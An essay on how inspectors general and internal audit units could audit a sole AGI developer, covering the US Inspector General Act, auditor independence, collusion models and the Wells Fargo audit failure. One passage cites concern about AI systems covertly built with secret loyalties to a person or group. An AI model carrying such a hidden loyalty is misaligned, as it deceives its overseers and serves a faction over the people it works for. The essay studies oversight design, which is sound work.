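# Inspectors general and internal audit as models for auditing an AGI developer

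## Auditors inside the organization they audit

An audit checks whether an organization, or part of it, meets a standard written in advance, such as an accounting rule, a law, a budget or the organization's own safety policy. The auditor should have no stake in the result. Companies, governments and international bodies hire outsiders for some audits, but many also employ permanent auditors with the right to open files and question people. These internal auditors can see far more than outside auditors do, but they work for the people they audit, or for someone close to them, who may be able to fire them.

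Legislatures and company boards have tried many ways to remove that power, or at least to discourage its use. The problem would be most serious in the only organization building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

### What Congress found at the health department

In 1975 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on how the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) caught fraud in its own programs, and found that it did so poorly. HEW ran about 300 programs, employed more than 129,000 people and expected to spend $118 billion in fiscal year 1976, over a third of the federal budget. Its central investigative office had ten investigators. Their backlog of cases grew from four years when the hearings opened in April to about ten years by the end of June.

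These figures come from the House Committee on Government Operations' *Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* (1976). More money would have fixed the staffing but not the reporting arrangements. Most of the department's fraud units reported to the officials who ran the programs the units were checking, so an honest report could embarrass the writer's own boss. The central office could not open an investigation without approval from the Secretary or Under Secretary. The department's Audit Agency had 884 authorized positions, and its charter gave the director direct access to the Secretary. But the director answered to the department's Comptroller, who also ran budget planning, payroll and data processing, all of which the Audit Agency had to audit. Frank DeGeorge, a Social Security official, told the subcommittee that "one should not monitor himself." The same committee wrote in a later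 report, *Statutory Offices of Inspector General (Leadership and Resources)* (1981), that in most cases the officials under investigation had hired and fired the investigators.

Even if no one is corrupt, staff may hold back when they know a report will make a superior look bad, and the superior, once warned, has little reason to pass the warning up. No one knows how much money this cost. HEW could not estimate its losses from fraud or even settle how many programs it had. Its officials gave Congress at least four different figures, from 250 to 320.

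Congress responded in October 1976 by passing a statute that created an inspector general for HEW, the head of an audit and investigation office inside the agency. The Department of Agriculture's experience shows why the statute mattered. Several of Agriculture's units had looked into the dealings of one man, Billie Sol Estes, over nearly ten years without sharing what they found. After the scandal broke, Secretary Orville Freeman put all the department's auditors and investigators under a single inspector general in 1962. Because Freeman had done this on his own authority, a later secretary, Earl Butz, could abolish the office the same way in 1974. A third secretary brought it back in 1977.

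That same year the House subcommittee examined other departments and found the same faults as at HEW in nearly all of them. The Department of Transportation had 116 separate audit and investigative units. Officials at some agencies had kept investigators away from suspected irregularities or ordered them to drop an open case. All twelve departments and agencies that the resulting bill covered opposed it, though most said they liked the idea in principle. The House still passed it by 388 votes to 6, the Senate passed it without dissent, and President Carter signed it on 12 October 1978.

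The Senate committee's report on the bill identified the fault that the new offices were supposed to cure: the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work under the person whose programs they audit. The Congressional Research Service, in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), still explains the office in those terms. Under the U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978*, the president appoints each of these inspectors general with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, but, as GAO, the congressional audit office, points out, the agency head may not prohibit or limit an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. (Congress later allowed exceptions at some agencies, on national security grounds.)

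This was a large improvement on HEW in 1975, but it moved the conflict of interest up to the president instead of removing it. The president also chooses the agency head, answers politically for what the agency does, and under the Act could still dismiss an inspector general as long as Congress was told why.

### Who does the auditing, and what counts as an audit

By July 2026 the United States had 70 statutory inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president appoints the 33 who serve the cabinet departments and larger agencies. The heads of smaller bodies, such as the National Science Foundation, appoint another 30. The remaining seven, including the CIA's, have their own statutes.

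Internal audit is the unit that checks whether a company's controls, risk management and governance work. Its head is usually called the chief audit executive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the standard arrangement, in which the unit is independent of management (the people who run the company day to day) and reports to the board of directors, typically through the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, the controls and the auditors. The unit gives the board assurance, an evidence-based statement that a control or process works. Most listed companies place internal audit within the Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance or security, who help and challenge those staff. Internal audit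 is the third line, which stays out of operations and tells the board whether the whole arrangement is working.

A national audit office, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits government departments without belonging to any of them. An internal audit service is part of the department it audits. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), which the world's national audit offices adopted and government auditors regard as the founding document of their field, says that such a service is necessarily subordinate to the head of its department but should be as independent as that position allows.

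An audit usually examines a whole program or process, while an investigation examines what particular people did and can lead directly to a prosecution or dismissal. The inspector general for veterans' affairs has used both to examine waiting times. The office measured how long veterans waited for care at medical facilities across a regional network in an audit, and separately investigated whether employees at a single medical center had manipulated the waiting-time records.

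Model evaluation is also related to auditing, but it tests the model, whereas an audit checks what the developer did. In an evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Many people call this an audit, and Schuett is willing to count METR, a research organization that tests AI models, as an auditor for some purposes, although METR does not describe itself that way. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. Running the test is an evaluation. An auditor would ask whether the developer tested the version it released, whether the board saw the result, and what happened to the last model that failed. A developer with excellent evaluations may still have no one in a position to ask these questions. If someone had altered the result, finding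 out who did it would be a matter for an investigation.

### Why put the auditor inside

If being inside brings subordination with it, the obvious remedy is to use outsiders only. There are good reasons why few large organizations do.

The most obvious advantage of working inside the organization is access. US inspectors general may go directly to their agency's records, subpoena documents, hire their own staff and take complaints from employees whose identity they must protect. According to the Congressional Research Service, being inside the agency also lets their staff learn its programs well enough to assess them in depth. Insiders can also hear of trouble early. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires inspectors general to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. If a problem is flagrant, the inspector general reports it to the agency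 head at once in a "seven-day letter", which the agency head must send on to Congress within a week.

All of these arguments apply to AI developers, and the one about early warning applies best. Schuett stresses that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed. An outside auditor who arrives shortly before a product launch will learn little about a system that the developer has been using internally for months. Schuett also expects an internal audit unit to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks than management alone would, and to give worried employees somewhere to report what they know.

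But an internal auditor can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the people they audit, whether through fear, favour or habit. Schuett lists capture by senior management among the main limitations of his own proposal. Capture can be hard to see from inside because much of the auditor's job is to be useful to the boss. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of Inspector General Act* (1998), the inspector general of HEW's successor department called the role a "difficult balancing act" between advising the Secretary and criticizing the Secretary's programs. The testimony credibly describes a successful working relationship, but such a relationship depends on the Secretary's goodwill, which is least reliable when an audit finds something damaging.

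### A developer with no rival

A sole AGI developer is an organization that is building AGI when no comparable organization is. Some AI governance plans would deliberately create something close to this by merging Western AGI efforts into one. The research organization Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A sole developer could be a private company that has outpaced or absorbed its competitors. Its auditor would be a chief audit executive, working under a chief executive and a board. The developer could also be a project inside a national executive, such as what Forethought calls a "Manhattan Project for AI". The natural auditor would then be an inspector general, and one head of government would have authority over both the project and its auditor.

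The third form is an international consortium. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note that the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026, includes a draft treaty for one, modelled on the satellite organization Intelsat. Its members would restrict large AI training runs outside the project, since a developer with at least a temporary monopoly has room to slow down. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority and major ones two-thirds. MacAskill says the specifics are almost certainly off, but the draft's list of major decisions does not include dismissing an auditor, so the United States could apparently do that alone. The project would also contract development out to one or more companies, so an auditor would have to deal with them as well as with a council of states.

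What changes, for an auditor, when there is only one developer?

An auditor who thinks the sole AGI developer's safety team is too small, or its tests too easy, has no second developer to compare it with. The House committee could compare departments and states. It could call HEW's ten investigators ridiculously inadequate because the Department of Agriculture, which spent less than a tenth as much, had more than 200. It could infer that a great deal of Medicaid fraud was going undetected because just three states accounted for 87% of about a thousand pending cases.

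Competing projects also do some of the checking, since they have both the knowledge and the motive to scrutinize one another's systems. Forethought argues that merging them leaves fewer people able and inclined to expose malpractice. It is particularly concerned about AI systems with secret loyalties, which somebody has covertly built to serve a particular person or group.

An expert who falls out with one of several developers can go and work for another. If there is only one developer, dismissal may well end an expert's work at the frontier, and everyone on the audit staff will know this. Auditors are vulnerable because they need a current understanding of the technology to audit it, and they can maintain that understanding only by working at the developer.

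Customers matter less, I would guess most readers will think, and that is probably right.

Competition rewards a safer product only to the extent that buyers want safety and can recognize it, as Forethought acknowledges, and buyers often cannot recognize it. Even so, a company that fires its head of audit today risks losing some clients to competitors, while a sole developer's clients would have no competitor to switch to.

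Centralizing development could also make an auditor's request for a month's delay easier to accept, because a developer with no rival close behind loses less by waiting. Forethought grants that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, although China might still be in the race. It calls the overall merits of centralizing very unclear, but tentatively leans against it because of the power it would concentrate.

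Government departments also rarely have rivals, and inspectors general have worked inside them for decades, so their record is the best evidence available. But although HEW was large, Congress could summon its officials, cut its budget and rewrite its statute. A sole AGI developer might become more powerful than the institutions meant to restrain it. When several projects compete, each must accept some restraints to stay in business. In a single project, Forethought argues, those restraints are a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. An audit office is a restraint of this kind, so the question is what could keep it in place once the people it audits want to remove it.

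## What it means for an auditor to be independent

Job security is only part of what the profession means by independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) writes the standards that most internal auditors follow. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair" the audit function's ability to work without bias. This definition concerns the auditor's circumstances, and the glossary has a separate term for the auditor's state of mind, objectivity, which it defines as an "unbiased mental attitude".

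An auditor can have independence or objectivity without the other. An auditor at the health department in 1975 could be objective even though she worked for the Comptroller whose payroll she was checking. An auditor is independent but not objective if nobody can dismiss him and he decided years ago that the company should not exist. Competence, which the IIA defines as knowledge, skills and abilities, is separate from both. A retired judge with life tenure might be independent and objective but unable to tell whether an AI developer's test for dangerous capabilities was too easy.

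An independent auditor still has a boss, but that boss should not be one of the people under audit. The Chartered IIA, the institute's British affiliate, repeats the statement in the standards that internal audit works best when it is independently positioned "with direct accountability to the board".

Auditors of federal, state and local programs in the US follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is close to the IIA's objectivity. An auditor has independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would see no reason to doubt the auditor's integrity or objectivity. This second test is useful because outsiders can't inspect an auditor's mind, so they need facts they can ask about, such as who pays the auditor.

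GAO also lists seven kinds of threat to independence:

| Threat | What may bend the auditor's judgment | One of GAO's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other stake | Negotiating for a job with the audited body |
| Self-review | Having to judge one's own earlier work | Auditing a system one designed |
| Bias | Political, ideological or social convictions | Strong preconceptions about a program's aims |
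| Familiarity | A close or long relationship | A senior auditor's long association with the audited body |
| Undue influence | Pressure from outside the audit office | A threat to replace the auditor over a report's contents |
| Management participation | Doing management's job for it | Voting on the audited body's board |
| Structural | The audit office's place in the organization | Sitting in the reporting line of the area under audit |

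Auditors must remove each threat to their independence or reduce it to a level that the reasonable outsider would accept. If they cannot, they should normally turn the audit down or stop it. That works for an accounting firm with other clients, but if an audit office inside a sole AGI developer turned down an audit for this reason, the subject might go unaudited.

Self-review would be a particular problem in auditing an AGI developer. The people best able to judge the developer's safety tests are often the people who designed them, and with only one developer there are few others to hire.

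### Six powers over an auditor

Dismissal, interference with pay, restrictions on funds and the power to overrule a report all belong mainly under undue influence. They should be considered separately because different people can hold these powers. Someone has to choose the auditor, set the auditor's pay, decide when the auditor leaves, fund the office, open the files and release the reports. An opponent who holds any one of these powers can do damage with it. For example, a minister who appoints the auditor can choose somebody timid, and a finance director who controls the budget can leave the office as short of investigators as the health department's was.

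Congress has moved several of these powers away from the agencies over decades, in steps that the Congressional Research Service traces. In 1988 it set a uniform salary rate for presidentially appointed inspectors general and gave each of their offices a separate appropriations account. In 2008 it gave inspectors general access to independent legal counsel and required them to post completed audits on their websites. In 2016 it strengthened their access to agency records. An inspector general with fairly secure pay, funding, access to records and ability to publish can still lose the job because the president wants somebody else.

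The power to remove the auditor matters more than the other five because it can serve the same purpose. A chief executive who can fire the auditor doesn't need to cut the auditor's salary or block a report, because the auditor will tone the report down to avoid being fired. But protection from removal is only part of independence. An auditor with no staff and no access to the files will find nothing, even if nobody can fire them.

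GAO's standards require surprisingly little protection against the removal of an audit office's head. An office that reports to outsiders can count as structurally independent in several ways. Some require that a legislature, or a governing body made up mostly of outsiders, oversee or control the head's dismissal. Another requires seven legal protections, but the only one about dismissal is that the legislature be notified and given the reasons, which need not be limited in any way. For an internal office that reports only within its organization, GAO asks that the head be "sufficiently removed from pressures" to report without fear of reprisal. This is a good aim, but it comes with no guidance on how to achieve it.

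### Why a supervisor might keep quiet

A standard economic model of this problem, set out in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has three parties. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, owns the business. An agent, such as a manager, does the work. A supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal.

The agent knows how hard the job is and the principal does not, so an agent with an easy job can pretend it is hard, do less and collect the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds out the truth and sometimes finds nothing. Because the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, the only lie the supervisor can tell is to claim to have found nothing. An agent with an easy job will pay the supervisor to tell that lie.

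In simplified form, let *R* be what the agent loses if the supervisor reports the truth, and let *b* be the supervisor's reward for reporting it. Favours usually lose some value on the way, since a consultancy or a nice office may be worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the giver. Let *k* be the fraction that survives. The agent will offer up to *R*, which is worth *kR* to the supervisor, so the two can profitably collude whenever

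*kR > b*.

The principal can prevent this by raising *b* to at least *kR*, or by changing the agent's contract so that there is less to hide. Both are expensive, so a corruptible supervisor is worth less than an incorruptible one, but still worth having. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* credits this last result to Tirole and shows that it holds even when the supervisor's evidence is unverifiable. This matters for AI because an auditor's most important finding may be a judgment, such as that a team understands its model less well than it thinks.

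*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) applied the model to auditing. In this version, shareholders can use internal or external auditors to check on a manager who has private information. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude. Audits are imperfect, and auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose. (In practice, internal auditors usually also know more than external ones, which is another reason to use them.)

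A manager who faces a bigger penalty will offer a bigger bribe, so harsher punishment does not simply deter more. In the simplified version above, if exposure costs the manager $100,000 and favours keep their full value, the auditor's reward for honesty has to be $100,000, and doubling the penalty doubles the reward required.

The other result is that the best contract may combine the two kinds of auditor, with external audits at random. Suppose external auditors recheck one in five of the internal auditor's clean reports and always find what is missing, and an internal auditor they catch pays $200,000. Suppressing a report then saves the manager only $80,000 on average and costs the internal auditor an expected $40,000. A reward of $40,000 is enough to keep the internal auditor honest, compared with $100,000 without the external audits.

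*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) argues that paying to prevent collusion can be too expensive, because the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing bribes. Tolerating some collusion may be sensible for a firm worried about padded expenses, but it is much less attractive when the collusion could conceal a dangerous AI system.

Few chief audit executives are likely to take bribes, but Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that an auditor and a manager can collude without a side deal. This requires that the auditor expects to gain from keeping the job, and that the manager can influence those gains and credibly threaten them. Whether the threat is credible depends on how the principal interprets a dispute between them. If the board tends to conclude that a difficult auditor is a bad one, both the auditor and the manager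 know that the manager can get the auditor fired by complaining.

Collusion can also happen before the supervisor has found anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) describes a case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. I suspect this kind is more common in real audit offices, and it is harder to catch because there is no suppressed report to find later.

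These models differ most from the cases that matter here in what they assume about the principal. In Tirole's model, the principal wants the truth. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* allows for a principal who colludes with the supervisor against the agent, and a real principal may simply prefer not to know. A board whose share value depends on the next model, or a president whose reputation depends on the project, might prefer an auditor who stays quiet. Paying the auditor more for honest reports will not help if the principal does not want them.

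### What an adverse report costs its author

Acemoglu's kind of collusion lends itself to simple arithmetic. The expected cost to an auditor of an adverse report is

chance of dismissal × yearly pay premium × years left,

where the chance of dismissal is the extra chance that the report creates, and the pay premium is what the job pays above the auditor's next best one. The figures below are invented. The premium is $200,000 a year throughout.

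| Auditor's position | Chance of dismissal | Years left | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-will removal | 30% | 10 | $600,000 |
| For-cause removal | 3% | 10 | $60,000 |
| Last year of a non-renewable term, at-will removal | 30% | 1 | $60,000 |
| Last year of a non-renewable term, for-cause removal | 3% | 1 | $6,000 |

At-will removal allows dismissal for any reason or none, while for-cause removal allows it only on listed grounds, such as misconduct. With these numbers, legal protection and a term about to expire are worth exactly the same, but the term helps only near its end. In the first year of a ten-year term, an auditor without legal protection is back at $600,000.

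The size of the premium matters as much as legal protection. The premium could be very large at a sole AGI developer, because no other employer would offer similar work. If it were $1 million a year, the auditor with for-cause protection and ten years left would face an expected cost of $300,000, half the unprotected auditor's expected cost at an ordinary firm.

An adverse report can also hurt an auditor's chances of a later job with the developer. Suppose the developer sometimes hires former auditors into five-year posts that pay $300,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. An agreeable auditor has a 50% chance of an offer, and one who has written an adverse report has a 10% chance. The report then costs its author, on average, 40% of the $1.5 million in extra pay, or $600,000. This cancels nearly all the benefit of the protections. The auditor in the last row of the table, who had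 $6,000 at stake, now has $606,000 at stake.

GAO's list of threats to independence covers an auditor who enters negotiations for a job with the audited body, but an auditor can hope for a job for years without negotiating. A permanent ban on working for the developer would deal with this, but it would also put off many of the experts one would want as auditors. A generous pension that auditors lose if they take such a job seems better to me, though it would be expensive.

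The formula counts the risk of reporting a finding but not the risk of burying it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers the concealment, and that the auditor then loses the same job. The premium and the years left now scale both expected losses equally, so an auditor about to leave has little to lose from either choice, and only the probabilities determine which is better. An auditor with a 30% chance of dismissal for reporting does better by keeping quiet, and one with a 3% chance does better by reporting, whether they have ten years left or one.

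A penalty for concealment that still applies after the auditor leaves the job can make reporting the better choice. With a $500,000 fine for concealing a finding, an unprotected auditor in the last year of a term faces an expected cost of $140,000 for staying silent and $60,000 for reporting, so reporting costs less. With ten years left, silence costs $500,000 and reporting costs $600,000, so silence still costs less. Fixed terms therefore work best alongside outside checks and penalties that continue after the auditor leaves.

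Real auditors also have consciences, and some would be proud to lose a job over an honest report. The arithmetic still matters for the others, and even for these auditors when they are tired.

### Who audits the auditor?

The most serious objection to giving auditors strong protection against removal is that a lazy, prejudiced or corrupt auditor could stay for years.

The usual reply, that auditors should answer for their conduct but not for their conclusions, works only if a third party judges their conduct. GAO makes roughly the same distinction. It treats anything that endangers an auditor's job as undue influence unless the reason is incompetence, misconduct or a lack of need for the audits. Someone must decide whether an auditor is incompetent, and management will often sincerely think so of an auditor who has just embarrassed it.

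The 2008 law that set up a joint council of US inspectors general also created an Integrity Committee within it to look into alleged wrongdoing by inspectors general and their senior staff. The committee's members are mostly inspectors general, with one representative each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. It handles noncriminal complaints, such as abuse of authority or gross mismanagement, and passes criminal ones to the Justice Department.

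The Integrity Committee's oversight of inspectors general does not work very well, judging by GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints. A single program manager reduced them to 460 cases, and the committee completed 15 investigations, about one for every 1,100 complaints.

The ratio alone proves little, since anyone can email a complaint and many complaints probably have no merit, but nobody can be sure. The committee's standards required a lawyer to check every complaint the manager called frivolous, but the chair dropped this check in January 2021 without recording the change.

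GAO then read the files of five completed investigations. By law the committee should finish within 150 days or keep Congress informed of the delay. The quickest of the five took 427 days and the slowest 1,246, or nearly three and a half years. The committee borrows its investigators from other inspectors general's offices, and those offices failed to send 37 of the 90 required monthly progress reports. None of the five files showed that anyone had checked whether the investigators were independent of the person under investigation.

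In four of the five cases, the committee's final report differed from its investigators' conclusions. In one, the investigators thought it more likely than not that the official had abused their authority, but the committee disagreed and gave no reason.

GAO chose the five cases by hand, so they may not be typical, but judging from them, bad inspectors general have little to fear. The system is also hard on good ones, who may spend three years under suspicion while a president who wants to remove them can point to an open investigation.

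I don't think this vindicates the objection, or at least not entirely, because much of what went wrong seems to have happened because the office was small and badly run. The committee had three full-time staff, one attorney on loan, and $1.3 million allocated for 2025. Its officials told GAO they struggled to find offices willing to lend investigators. The inspectors general of the Defense and Agriculture departments, by contrast, have their own trained staff for investigating senior officials. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and the House Oversight Committee (2026), whose leaders had requested the review, followed up with a letter in July.

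Other weaknesses are part of the design. Inspectors general judge other inspectors general, which is close to what GAO calls a familiarity threat. The committee can only send findings and recommendations to whoever appointed the inspector general, and that person decides what to do. For the largest agencies, that person is the president, so an inspector general the president likes may escape punishment for real misconduct. The president can also dismiss an inspector general without any finding from the committee.

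The committee itself is vulnerable. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, the Trump administration tried in September 2025 to shut down the council that houses it.

Adding another watchdog above the committee would only raise the same question about that watchdog. But in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), Kofman and Lawarree assume that any supervisor can be corrupted, and show that a principal can still deter collusion by hiring a second supervisor and arranging their rewards so that each checks the other. The US government has a loosely similar arrangement. GAO reviews the inspectors general's committee, and GAO has its own inspector general, who is seeking a guaranteed minimum budget, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 1, 2025 through March 31, 2026* (2026). GAO left that office out of its review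 to avoid judging its own auditor.

These arrangements need several audit offices with comparable skills. The inspectors general's council can draw on 74 members. A sole AGI developer would have one audit office, and perhaps hardly anyone outside it would understand the technology well enough to judge whether an auditor was doing the job badly or was just inconvenient.

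## Whom the head of audit reports to

A chief audit executive usually has two bosses. The administrative reporting line runs to whoever handles daily matters such as expenses and office space, often the chief executive. The functional reporting line runs to whoever approves the auditor's plan, budget, appointment, pay and removal, which in a well-run company is the board or its audit committee. This separation lets the chief executive handle the auditor's daily matters without being able to block an audit.

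Organization charts are a poor guide to who holds which reporting line. If the chart shows the auditor reporting to the audit committee, but the finance chief writes the audit budget and decides the auditor's bonus, then the finance chief is largely the auditor's functional boss.

According to *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, a comparison of the old and new rules, the earlier standards explicitly suggested a "dual-reporting relationship" to give the chief audit executive "direct and unrestricted access" to both senior management and the board. Under the current standards, according to the compliance publisher Wolters Kluwer (2024), the board or audit committee approves internal audit's charter, mandate, plan, budget and resources. The board also authorizes the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive.

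The current standards are weakest on pay. Under them, the board only gives management input on the chief audit executive's pay and performance review, whereas the old standards listed approval of the auditor's pay among the board's functions. A chief executive who cannot fire the auditor may therefore still set the auditor's bonus. A company can go beyond the current standards by having its board approve the auditor's pay, which would cost almost nothing.

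Both of these reporting lines stay inside the company. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) forbid auditors to disclose confidential information to unauthorized parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. An auditor whose board ignores a finding may therefore have nobody else to tell. Under this exception, though, the auditor of a sole AGI developer could send serious findings to a regulator if a law required it.

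### The inspector general's line to Congress

US inspectors general already have a reporting line outside the organization, since they report to Congress as well as to the agency head. But Congress lacks the powers of a functional boss. It receives their reports and approves their funding, but can remove them only through impeachment, which is cumbersome. At large agencies, the power to dismiss an inspector general belongs to the president, not the agency head.

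| | Chief audit executive | Inspector general of a large agency | Inspector general of a small agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Management, with the board's authorization | President, with the Senate's consent | Agency head or governing board |
| Who can dismiss | Management, with the board's authorization | President | Agency head or governing board |
| Who supervises day to day | Usually the chief executive | Agency head | Agency head or governing board |
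| Who hears the findings besides management | Audit committee | Congress and the public | Congress and the public |

A company's audit committee receives the head of audit's findings and can also protect that person's job. Congress can receive all of an inspector general's findings and still be unable to prevent the inspector general's removal. However, an audit committee can keep a report private, which is much harder to do with an inspector general's report that is already online.

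According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspector general gives the agency head a report on the office's work twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October. The report includes earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out and how much money they might save. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to the relevant committees of Congress and 60 days to make it public. The agency head may add comments but may not change the report.

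Individual reports come out much faster. An inspector general must post every audit, inspection or evaluation report online within three days of giving the final version to the agency head. The same rule covers any other document that recommends corrective action, and any member of Congress can ask for a copy.

If an inspector general finishes an audit on 10 March, it must be online by 13 March. The semiannual report that mentions it reaches the agency head by 30 April, Congress by 30 May and the public by 29 June. By the time Congress receives that report, the audit has been public for eleven weeks. The semiannual report is still useful, mainly because it keeps old recommendations from being forgotten.

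The three-day clock starts only when a report is final, and a serious audit can take many months. The seven-day letter is meant for problems that cannot wait that long. The agency head has a week to pass it on to Congress and may not alter it. Nearly all statutory inspectors general have a duty to write one when a problem is serious enough. (The laws governing those at GAO and the Capitol Police do not mention it, though they may send such letters anyway.)

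The letter goes through the agency head, which is a little odd because the agency head may be its subject. This gives the agency head a week's warning and time to prepare a reply. It may also get the problem fixed before anyone sends a letter, since an agency head who knows that one is coming has a strong reason to act.

None of these channels requires Congress to act. A committee that does not want to embarrass the president can read a seven-day letter and do nothing. Publication helps because journalists, courts and the other party can read the same findings.

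Under the national security exception, some agency heads, including the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the director of the CIA, can also stop an audit before it produces any findings. Congress must receive an explanation when they do. The inspectors general of the CIA and the wider intelligence community must also certify in each semiannual report whether they had full and direct access to the information they needed, so there should at least be a record of any refusal.

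For an AGI project inside the government, this exception could easily apply to most audits. The project might well sit in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and almost everything about it could count as a national security matter. An audit of whether outsiders could steal the project's model certainly would. The official whose security was being audited could therefore stop the audit on security grounds, and a few members of Congress would learn of it afterwards.

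Publication would also need some care, whoever ran the project, because a detailed report on weak security would help thieves. The auditor could publish the existence and date of a serious finding and whether management has fixed it, and send the details only to a cleared body outside the project. That would keep the most valuable part of the three-day rule, which is that management does not decide whether anyone hears about a finding.

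### Do auditors speak more freely to a committee?

A manager who dislikes a finding may press the auditor to soften it or leave it out. Some of these requests are reasonable, since auditors make mistakes, but an auditor who reports to that manager will find it hard to refuse the unreasonable ones.

The standard remedy is to have the auditor report to the audit committee instead of management. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) noticed that nobody had properly tested whether this works. They ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, varying the level of fraud risk and whether the auditor reported to management or to the audit committee. They also conducted a survey.

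Auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management, the opposite of what the remedy was meant to achieve. They saw more danger to themselves in reporting a high risk to the committee than in reporting it to management.

This makes sense because telling the audit committee that a division looks vulnerable to fraud amounts to accusing the manager in front of the manager's own bosses, while telling the manager privately gives them a chance to deal with it quietly. The committee will ask awkward questions but meets only occasionally, and the auditor has to work with the manager the next morning. Tirole's model of the corruptible supervisor gives the same result. The manager has more to lose from a truthful report when the person receiving it has the power to punish, and so has more reason to pressure the auditor.

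The experiment is limited because it measured ratings of risk in a test, and real auditors with real evidence of fraud might behave better or worse. A reasonable conclusion is that moving the reporting line does not protect auditors if management can still retaliate against them. The committee that hears the bad news should also control the auditors' pay and careers. The result does not mean that auditors should go back to reporting to management, because a frank report is of little use if the only person who reads it is the one who caused the problem.

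There is little other experimental evidence, and it does not support the simple remedy. In a survey experiment with certified internal auditors in Australia, a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to affect whether they would report a breakdown in risk procedures to it. Their own involvement in running the company's risk management did affect this. The experiment showed neither the harm that Norman and colleagues found nor any benefit. It also suggests that an AGI developer should worry about whether its auditors helped to design its safety procedures, as well as where they send their reports.

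### The chief auditor of Wells Fargo

David Julian, who became chief auditor of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, in 2012, had very nearly the reporting line that the standards recommend. He ran a department of about 1,100 people and reported to the chair of the board's Audit and Examination Committee. When an acting successor took over in 2018, the bank said that audit would continue to report to the committee "and administratively" to the chief executive, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

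While Julian was chief auditor, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized. The directors say they learned only in September 2016, from the bank's settlements with the Los Angeles City Attorney and two federal regulators, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for this kind of misconduct. The source is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the independent directors' own account of an investigation that four of them conducted with the help of an outside law firm.

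One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought a case against Julian in January 2020. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC issued its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). It found that Julian had known about the misconduct since at least 2013, when he read about it in the *Los Angeles Times* and raised it at a meeting of senior managers. The bank's own risk reports then rated it a high risk almost continuously until 2016. Yet from 2014 to 2016 his department planned just one audit that would have looked for it directly in the branches.

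In June 2015 the OCC told the bank that its auditors were doing too little about sales practices, and the bank promised a comprehensive approach. In October, Paul McLinko, the director in charge of auditing the retail bank, approved a narrower version of the audit that left out sales practices. The papers sent to the audit committee in November and the following February still described an audit of "account opening and sales practices." Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016. Even after that, the committee's papers did not make the change clear.

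The OCC also found that Julian misled the board with overly positive reports. His annual assessments for 2013, 2014 and 2015 praised the retail bank's controls and culture. In May 2015, shortly after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, he told the board's Risk Committee that his auditors had found nothing systemic. The bank's chief risk officer could not remember Julian raising serious concerns with the board before October 2016. When the scandal broke, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did."

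Some warnings never reached Julian. In January 2013 the bank's head of investigations told one of McLinko's staff that sales integrity was his greatest concern, and that he blamed much of the problem on sales goals and pressure. The employee emailed this to McLinko, who did not recall passing it on. That November, McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers who might have been faking deposits into new accounts. He admitted that he had not read all of it or shared it with Julian. The OCC concluded that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the retail bank. Having the chief auditor report directly to the committee does not fix a lack of independence in an auditor one level down.

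According to the Wells Fargo report, the auditors kept giving the retail bank good marks. In 2013 they rated its system for catching improper sales "Effective" because it identified the offenders and the bank dismissed them. By that reasoning, a rise in dismissals could look like evidence that the system was working. The auditors also examined the bank's pay plans, mostly by reading the plan documents, and decided that customer service and sales quality adequately balanced the incentive to sell. They did not interview bankers about how the plans worked in practice. They thought it was up to the business, which had set the sales goals, to ask why so many employees were cheating.

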